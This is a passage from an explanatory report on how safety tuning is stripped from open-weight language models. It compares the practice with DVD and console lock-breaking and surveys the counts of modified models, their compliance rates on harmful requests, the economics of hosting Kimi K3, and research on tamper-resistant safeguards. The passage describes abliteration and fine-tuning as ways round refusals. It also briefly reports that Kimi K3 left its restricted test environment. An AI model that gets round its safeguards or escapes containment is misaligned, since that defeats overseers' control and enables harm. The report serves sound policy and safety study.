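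A modified model can also be worse than the original, whereas a decrypted DVD looks almost the same as the encrypted one. The first shared copy of a modified model may therefore not satisfy everyone, and several people may keep working on better ones. The formula treats F as a single cost, but for a model it may be spread over a series of smaller efforts, each of which improves the copies available to later users.

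Section 1201 would probably not help developers much. It protects measures that control access to copyrighted works or protect a copyright owner's rights in them. Safety tuning doesn't control access to the weights, which anyone can download, or prevent people from copying them. Many open licences also let people change the model. A law against distributing modified models would need a different basis, and the history of DeCSS suggests it would work better against large websites than against people who already had copies.

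The darknet paper's exception for slow spread could still apply to some models. A model small enough for a laptop is often a file of a few gigabytes, about the size of a film on DVD, and easy to share over a modern connection. A very large model may also be free to download but far too expensive for most people to run. If websites refused to host modified models, people would also have to find them through smaller groups. But Biddle and colleagues warned that small groups can share popular material very efficiently once a few active members belong to several groups.

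## How fast and how widely open-weight models are modified

Historians know when DeCSS first broke the protection on DVDs and roughly how many websites carried the program. Researchers have counted modified copies of open-weight models in much more detail than they have recorded when the first ones appeared.

### A short record of dates

Most public modified models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The site shows when each one went online, so somebody could work out how long each major release went unmodified, but none of the large surveys includes these figures. The dates below come from research papers and news reports that happen to give them.

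| Model | Weights released | First modified version on record | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | October 2023 | about 3 months |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | March 2025 | none from outsiders by 8 November 2026 | over 19 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | under a month |
| Kimi K3.1 (Moonshot AI) | after 27 July 2026 | by 11 November 2026 | under 4 months |

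The Llama 2 entry is historical and refers to the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, which cost under $200. The three months probably reflect how long the researchers took to do the work and write it up. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that another early team needed only about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 answer nearly everything it had refused. Hobbyists may have published a modified copy before either team reported its results.

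*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety testing with security partners. A start-up launched a modified version on 31 August, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. But the start-up may have had little to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple tricks usually got past the model's safeguards. If they are right, the short interval reflects weak safeguards, just as the Wii's one month in Steil's table reflected a weak lock.

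The Kimi K3.1 entry gives only an upper limit on the time between release and modification. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found a version of K3.1 on Hugging Face that its creator advertised as unrestricted. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, came out on 27 July, so K3.1 must have come out later. Stokel-Walker also found modified versions of DeepSeek V4.1, but they add little to the record without the dates they first appeared.

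OLMo 2 32B is the most informative case because outsiders seem to have left it alone. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten models (abliteration is one way of removing safety tuning). The public could already download modified versions of nine of them, but the author found none of OLMo 2 32B. The author then made and published five, so the model's safety tuning had lasted that long because nobody had tried to remove it, or at least nobody had published the result.

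These cases fit the weak form of the claim about locks, but they are too few to show how long it typically takes for a model's refusals to be removed after release. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, says that large open models have lost their refusals within days of release, but it does not give the dates. That is plausible, since Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that an automated tool could remove refusals in as little as a few minutes. For a model that runs on ordinary computers, the delay now depends mainly on whether anyone is interested in removing them.

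### How many modified models there are

Researchers have used different methods to find modified models, and their totals are not directly comparable.

For their cybercrime study *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 17,000 models from Hugging Face. They began with about 1,200 that clearly lacked safeguards and the same number that had them. Their software classified the rest by tracing the models and training data each developer had built on. It identified 11,598 models without safeguards. The researchers tested 84 of these, chosen at random, and all of them lacked safeguards.

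Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. One search word was "roleplay", so the total may include some models that nobody had modified to refuse less.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), is the newest large survey. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories. The firm used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the search results and exclude about 30% as irrelevant, but no human checked the classifications.

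Two more recent counts are lower than 10a Labs' because they leave out models without certain labels, so they are not evidence of a decline. Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified in one particular way, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also cited a finding by NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that these models now outnumber those modified in other ways. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, using three common labels.

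All the large totals include many duplicates. Of 10a Labs' 12,360 repositories, only 3,471 were original modified models, while 8,164 were compressed copies, which store the same model in a smaller file or a different format so that it can run on a home computer. The rest were mixtures of several models and collections of training data. Compressed copies made up about 75% of Lin and colleagues' total.

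On average, other people repackaged each original 2.4 times, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies. Without that producer the average is 1.9. In the formula for DVDs, repackaging lowers c, the effort each further user needs, but not F, the effort needed for the first break. It also makes takedowns less effective, because removing the original leaves the copies in place.

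The originals are therefore a better measure of how often people remove safety tuning, and their number has also grown quickly. 10a Labs found about 89 new ones a month before an automated removal tool came out in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. More than 150 a month came from other methods or from producers who did not name their method, which is still well above the old rate. The tool probably caused most of the increase, but interest seems to have grown as well.

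The number of known producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 over the same few months. Just under half of the people who used the new tool published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used older methods that relied on further training. Console hacking needed a small number of experts, whereas the removal of safety tuning now has many regular producers, most of whom did not develop the method they use.

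People mostly modify models that are already popular. Versions of Meta's Llama made up about half of the repositories Sokhansanj studied. Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% of the total before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, as they became more widely used. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. The simpler explanation is that fewer people wanted them, though Sokhansanj suggests that their safety tuning may be harder to remove. Size matters too, since 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' survey hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on ordinary laptops and gaming computers.

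### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across all the modified models in the survey, with no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single unmodified model of the kind people run at home, had 38.4 million.

Lin and colleagues' figures imply a much higher total of about 179 million downloads, from an average of 15,461 for each of 11,598 models. The difference is largely because they counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had safety tuning. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, which its developer published without safety tuning. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of the 179 million, and several of the other nine are also early models that never had refusals to remove.

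Neither total gives the number of users, which could be much smaller or larger than the number of downloads. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who rents a new cloud computer each day may download the same model each time. One person can also download a model and give it to a hundred friends, and no website will record those copies.

Applications are a slightly better sign of use, because somebody has to build them. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a modified model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool came out. 10a Labs attributes the increase to a popular program for running models at home, which let users install a modified model with one command.

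If that is right, making modified models easier to install did more to spread their use than making them easier to produce. The DVD formula predicts this pattern. Once a few good copies exist, lowering F only adds more copies, while lowering c lets more people use the existing ones. Of the applications, 30% used one family of modified models, even though thousands of others were available.

Distribution depends on a few people. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and in Sokhansanj's survey the top twenty accounts accounted for 85.8% of downloads. Sharing on Gnutella was similarly concentrated. Hugging Face removed one of the three accounts and its 936 copies after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs says other copies of those files remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had already found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

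### How modified models answer harmful requests

A model can be labeled as never refusing and still refuse, so Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether the models had complied, and on a sample of 300 answers its judgments almost always matched Sokhansanj's own.

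The gap is large, but compliance includes partial answers, and the two groups come from different original models, so some of the gap may have existed before modification. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, which raises its group's average. The other four averaged about 14%.

Lin and colleagues' test is stronger in one respect, because they compared some modified models with the originals. Models modified by further training complied with 78% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the originals. For the kind of removal that NCITE studied, the figures were 68% and 13%. Across all the models, compliance was 69% without safeguards and 23% with them. But they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless. To allow for this, they had two other AI models score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average scores were above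 4 for models without safeguards and below 2 for the rest.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot in July 2026 produced the highest figures. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The organisation included two modified models from public websites as a worst case, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of answers were full refusals, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when a request claimed to be for research instead of stating a harmful purpose. Removing a model's safety tuning makes less difference than the 100% suggests if the model already complies with many requests that claim to be for research.

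None of these figures measures how good the answers were. Sokhansanj found that 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. From this and earlier research, Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove safety tuning without making the models less capable. But a modified model can write fluently and still be worse at chemistry or programming than before, and Sokhansanj's test would not have detected this. Tech Against Terrorism warns that modified models, especially the largest ones, can perform measurably worse.

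If removing a model's safety tuning also makes it less capable, the tuning still gives people a little protection, because the modified model is less useful for causing harm. Nobody has measured this loss of ability across the thousands of models in the surveys. It probably varies widely, because the people who modify them range from careful specialists to beginners.

### What people want modified models for

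Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their models for stated uses. A model can have more than one:

| Stated use | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Sexual storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
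| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Where the description names a particular use, it is usually sexual. Of the 52 commercial websites that the researchers linked to models without safeguards, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users and charged at least $19.99 a month for membership. Some of its users tried to get round its rules against role-play involving child sexual abuse.

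A description is weak evidence of motive, because the largest category, general uncensored content, could cover a novelist or a fraudster, and criminals have no reason to advertise their plans. Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. Most of the 32 promoted applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build one. This low count may understate use, since people who run a model at home have no need to mention it on a forum.

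Estimates of how many applications are malicious vary widely. 10a Labs classed 25% of its 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues found only 14 of 229 applications from the same website (6%) to be malicious, and thought most of the others had harmless purposes. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs used a broader definition, which included content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and used an AI model to classify the applications. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many users intend harm.

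Some people only want fewer refusals of harmless requests. According to 商傳媒, the start-up that modified GLM-5.3 was apparently selling to programmers who found mainstream models too cautious, and it offered the model for both security testing and hacking. Its products still refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Security researchers can also legitimately use models that will imitate an attacker. NCITE's Samuel Hunter told NPR that police could use such a model to simulate a terrorist plot.

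There are also reports of clearly criminal interest. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit organisation, reported that someone in a chat room that supported Islamic State claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building. These reports are anecdotes, and the person may have been boasting.

Steil's division between hobbyists and pirates only partly fits this record. The programmers and security researchers are like the people who wanted Linux on an Xbox, because they object to a restriction aimed at somebody else. Criminals are like pirates, because they want what the lock was meant to prevent. The largest visible group wants sexual fiction and has no close counterpart among console hackers. Some model developers refuse to provide such fiction, while others would allow much of it.

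These groups end up with much the same software, as they did on the first Xbox. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models without safeguards complied with 89% of requests for malware but only 40% of requests for adult content. People who want role-play may therefore download a model that complies more often with requests for malware than with the requests they wanted it for. Sokhansanj found that compliance with harmful instructions, including requests for help with fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

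Steil's argument about the Xbox implies that developers could shrink this shared audience by refusing fewer harmless requests. But a few producers already supply most of the modified copies, and some of them would continue for other reasons.

### Weidmann's defence of unrestricted models

One of those reasons is political. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for automatically removing safety tuning, calls such tuning "censorship". In interviews with NPR and Stokel-Walker, he made several arguments for unrestricted models.

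Weidmann compares an AI model to a search engine, which people can use for many purposes, and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools." In November 2026, Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing the restrictions merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

The comparison with search engines was stronger when models mainly repeated what was on the web. In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find by searching in a similar time. It judged that 15 of the 27 models had given at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this. Models can also write and test working code, which a search engine cannot do. Hunter is more worried about encouragement. Some modified models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and a lonely person might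 take that as support.

Weidmann also objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". This complaint is reasonable for refusals that reflect a company's taste or fear of bad publicity, but less convincing for refusals to help with fraud or weapons, because most societies forbid those things for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

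Weidmann's most serious argument, made to NPR, is that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever." AI companies and governments can use models without the refusals that the public gets. But open weights already give the public most of a model's abilities, and for most purposes the refusals take away little. Removing the refusals mainly adds the ability to do things that developers consider dangerous, and powerful people gain that ability too. The argument would be stronger if developers used safety tuning to stop people from criticising governments or companies, as Chinese rules on political content require some developers to do.

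Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work made the most popular kind of removal possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

Hugging Face has not settled whether to host models whose refusals have been removed. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals may not have been designed for either purpose. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later the same creator still offered another modified version there, under a less provocative name, to anyone who accepted the conditions.

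Weidmann is preparing for stricter enforcement by ensuring that the tool stays available if websites take down modified models. People with little expertise could then replace a removed model by making their own, which would take some time and computing power. DVD users couldn't do this with DeCSS in 1999, so when a copy was removed, they had to look for another.

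## Kimi K3: an open model too large for home hardware

The models that people modify most often have 3 to 8 billion parameters and run on ordinary laptops and gaming computers. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, at least 350 times as many. Moonshot began offering it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

K3 complicates the comparison between models and decrypted films. Anyone can copy the file, but few people own a machine that can run it.

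### Easy to copy, hard to run

Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with a two-terabyte disk and a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download them in about 35 hours.

Running K3 is much harder because the weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. The model contains hundreds of specialised parts called experts, but uses only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to AMD (2026), which makes GPUs, about 103 billion parameters are in use at any moment, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

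AMD ran K3 on a single server with eight data-centre GPUs, each with about 309 gigabytes of memory. The weights filled about 205 gigabytes of each GPU, and a conversation of a million tokens would add roughly 15 more. *Kimi K3*, a guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models, also gives eight of the newest GPUs as the minimum and recommends several servers for real traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for commercial use, according to the cloud company Northflank.

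The day after the weights came out, the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on older hardware, using 32 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total. These companies sell hardware or computing time and want K3 to look manageable, but 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each do have enough memory to hold K3, at 2,560 gigabytes in total.

At Hyperstack's price, an eight-hour day costs $512 and a month of continuous use costs about $46,000. Most hobbyists would find even $512 too much for something they can do at home with a smaller model. A criminal group or a university laboratory could easily afford a few days.

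Compression will not make K3 small enough for laptops soon. People often shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, but Moonshot has already done much of this, and K3 uses about 4.5 bits per parameter. A copy half the size would have little more than two bits per parameter and would still need about 780 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4.5 gigabytes at K3's present precision.

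### A government test of K3's hacking ability

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before its weights were public. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One of their tests simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The other, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each.

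| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (the best two) |
| Chrome flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

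The single complete attack shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once somebody has given it access. With one success in ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

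K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. For an attacker, the gap between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than in the table, because the stronger models may refuse to help.

### What there was to remove

Removing K3's safety tuning would have helped an attacker very little with hacking, because the tuning barely restricted that use. The time anyone took to publish a modified copy is therefore no measure of how well K3 was protected against hacking. AISI found that safeguards also barely hindered its tests of other recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task.

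K3 did refuse requests on other subjects. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the official weights at a hosting company that added no filter. K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and only 4% of harmless ones. The audit was small and done by one person, and an appendix gives different figures for what seems to be the same test, so 86.5% is only a rough guide. The result is still good evidence that the weights contained some safety tuning.

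In another part of the audit, K3 tried to persuade users of clearly harmful things in 58% of trials at the outside host, but never did so through Moonshot's own service. Agarwal had also turned off the model's reasoning at the outside host, so either the missing filter or the missing reasoning could explain the difference.

By 2 August, six days after the weights came out, people had publicly listed copies of K3 that they described as modified. If those copies work, K3's first-workaround time was less than a week. But nobody seems to have published an independent test of one, so there is no good evidence of how much they still refuse or how much ability they have lost.

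They could plausibly work. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Most smaller models labelled as modified have also complied with harmful requests far more often than unmodified ones. But thousands of people can try a bad copy of a small model and complain about it, whereas few who see a listing for K3 can run it, so a false description could go unnoticed for longer. A full day on Hyperstack's machines costs about $1,500, so cost is not a good reason for the lack of tests.

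The record for K3's successor is similar. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. The weights were still unavailable on 26 October, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), but TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found a K3.1 version advertised as unrestricted, so its creator needed at most 16 days and probably about a week. Again, the evidence is an advertisement rather than a test. But models of this size seem to attract people who try to remove the safety tuning, or at least claim to have done it, about as quickly as small ones do.

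### When somebody else owns the machines

Moonshot itself lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for K3 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling it, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot benefit from computers that other companies had already bought.

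Willison found seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day of its release. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs about two cents at that price, and the user needs only a cheap computer and an account.

A company could offer a modified copy in the same way. It would not need to improve or shrink the copy, because a modified K3 runs on the same machines as the original. K3's size is therefore a logistical barrier that keeps people from running the model themselves, but a single company could remove that barrier for all of them by serving the modified copy. In the formula for DVDs, c would fall from the cost of renting 32 GPUs to the cost of opening an account.

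Such a service could probably pay for itself. If it had about 14,000 users, as many as the role-play service that Lin and colleagues described, and one in six paid that service's minimum of $19.99 a month, it would take in about $47,000 a month. That is just enough to rent Hyperstack's 32 GPUs continuously. Those GPUs might be too slow for all the customers at busy times, and the company would have other costs, but a small business could afford sums of this size.

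Hosting also restores some of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights. Customers never have a copy of the model, so the host has the same controls over them as the developer of a closed model. The authorities can also cut off all of a host's customers at once by shutting it down, which they could not do with a modified model running on a hundred thousand laptops.

In Agarwal's audit, K3 refused or failed to answer 70% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous when it was accessed through Moonshot's own service, compared with 4% at the outside host. Agarwal attributes the difference to a filter that Moonshot runs in front of the model. A filter this strict may stop some misuse, but it also gives people with harmless questions a reason to move to a host without one.

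OpenAI also used its power as a host to cut off Agarwal. On 6 August the audit tested OpenAI's models for comparison on biology questions with possible weapons uses, and by 8 August Agarwal had lost access. However, OpenAI acted only after its models had answered, and the user it blocked was a safety researcher.

Companies that rent out GPUs are less able to act than companies that serve a model. They know who their customers are but usually not what software those customers run, and a customer who rents 32 GPUs for a month looks much like any other AI business. The rental companies can still investigate complaints. A marketplace like OpenRouter can also make a host that serves modified models harder to find by removing its listing.

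K3's licence lets Moonshot keep some power over large hosts. A company that sells access to AI models, with revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivatives commercially. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 only required large companies to display the model's name. Moonshot probably made this change for money, but it could use the agreements to require filters or forbid modified copies. That would give it more power than Linksys had over people who downloaded its router code.

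It would not cover smaller hosts, which need no agreement, or those willing to ignore the licence. A host in a country that does not enforce such rules could serve customers anywhere, as SlySoft did from Antigua. A government or a rich criminal group can buy the machines and avoid hosts.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The joint test compared K3 with closed models at a single point in time. AISI has also measured how many months open models lag behind closed ones, by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. This lag gives network defenders time to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards.

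AISI found that the leading open-weight models of early and mid-2026 trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the simulated company network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

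Open models were also cheaper to use. A full run at the network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models that AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more. Even so, an attacker can cheaply use a model too large for a home computer by running it on someone else's hardware.

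AISI planned to measure K3 in the same way once the weights were public, but does not seem to have published the result. In August, Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reported that K3 had left its restricted environment during another cybersecurity test but had not tried to hack anything outside it. The article gives no new estimate of the gap.

Later measurements of other models don't show the gap continuing to shrink. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking and puts it six to seven months behind. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reported the finding in October. Epoch uses different tests from AISI, so the larger figure does not prove that the gap has grown.

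Estimates of how far an open model trails the frontier can differ by months depending on the test, even for a single model. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, but CAISI put it about eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a gap of only 93 days in general ability for K3.1 Pro on 3 December.

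An average gap may also be a poor guide to sudden advances. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger defences than the one K3 faced and was built without a deliberate way in. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027. But AISI had warned that its earlier estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models began to make in April 2026.

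Moonshot has made keeping the gap a rule for its own releases. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company does not want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months.

To reduce that ability, Moonshot filtered the data it used to train K3 further into K3.1 Pro, removing security-related material but keeping general programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws, the released model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering. The failure rate doubled, but K3.1 Pro was still better at these attacks than K3. Some of the ability may come from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to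 remove, and K3's original training took place before the filtering began.

Moonshot's rule also allows open models to become more dangerous every time a closed developer releases a stronger one. It compares K3.1 Pro with closed models only on ability and does not account for the controls that closed developers keep. An open model three months behind could therefore give attackers abilities that they could previously use only under a company's monitoring.

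## Attempts to make safety tuning hard to remove

Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data to make the model worse at hacking, rather than more likely to refuse. A model that never learned the dangerous material has nothing to unlock. A developer can instead let the model learn the material and then train its safeguards to survive any later training by others, which is closer to building a stronger device lock.

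Researchers test both approaches by fine-tuning the finished model, which means training it further, on the kind of material its developer wanted to keep from users. They record how many steps or tokens of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Each step takes computing time, so these counts also roughly indicate how much computing time it takes to remove the safeguard.

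### Training a safeguard to survive

Fine-tuning removes ordinary refusal training within a handful of steps. Some researchers considered preventing this intractable when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR.

TAR trains a model to resist tampering by simulating it. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and the developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attempt would achieve less. The developer repeats this hundreds of times. Each adjustment has to balance resisting the attacker with keeping the model's ordinary abilities, and the developer decides how much to prioritize each.

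The main test used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it, and guessing scores 25%. These are the biosecurity results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long:

| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before tampering | Biosecurity score after tampering | Score on other subjects |
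|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU hid the knowledge, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. TAR kept most of it hidden after fine-tuning, but lowered the model's score on other subjects by almost 13 points.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR and 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR held up less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not simulated.

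Methods for making safety tuning hard to remove have done worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred training steps. Inventors can test only the attacks they think of, and they have little reason to look for more once their method withstands those.

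*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test for comparing safeguards fairly. This is the study of 21 open-weight models that the University of Waterloo publicised. Five of the models are hardened versions of a single Llama model, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Hossain and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. After tampering, every model could reach at least 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

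The hardened models did little better than the others. The version with TAR had a worst score 0.12 lower than the same model without it, but it had lost more than half of its general knowledge score before anyone tampered with it. Hossain and colleagues then hardened three models themselves using seven published defences, none of which withstood full-strength tampering while preserving the model's abilities.

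Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attempt to remove safety tuning. One, after careful adjustment, cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might stop somebody who tries once and gives up, but such a person could download a modified copy instead.

Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakened refusals in these tests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore remove some of the model's safety tuning by accident. This has no obvious parallel among device locks, since people unlock devices such as consoles deliberately.

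### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried data filtering on a larger scale than earlier public studies. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and the strictest filter discarded all of them, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a small AI model to recheck flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

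The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder of two forms of the WMDP biology questions. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model.

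A filtered model can still use knowledge that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences held once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search for technical information better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Nobody had tested this with large models.

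The tests also measured only factual knowledge, and making a weapon would require practical skills that multiple-choice questions cannot assess. The models were weak by current standards because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When earlier researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering can do little about hateful speech or simple fraud, and developers will still need to train models to refuse such requests. Filtering may also work poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need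 much of the same knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. They expected this to strengthen the filter, but it brought no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

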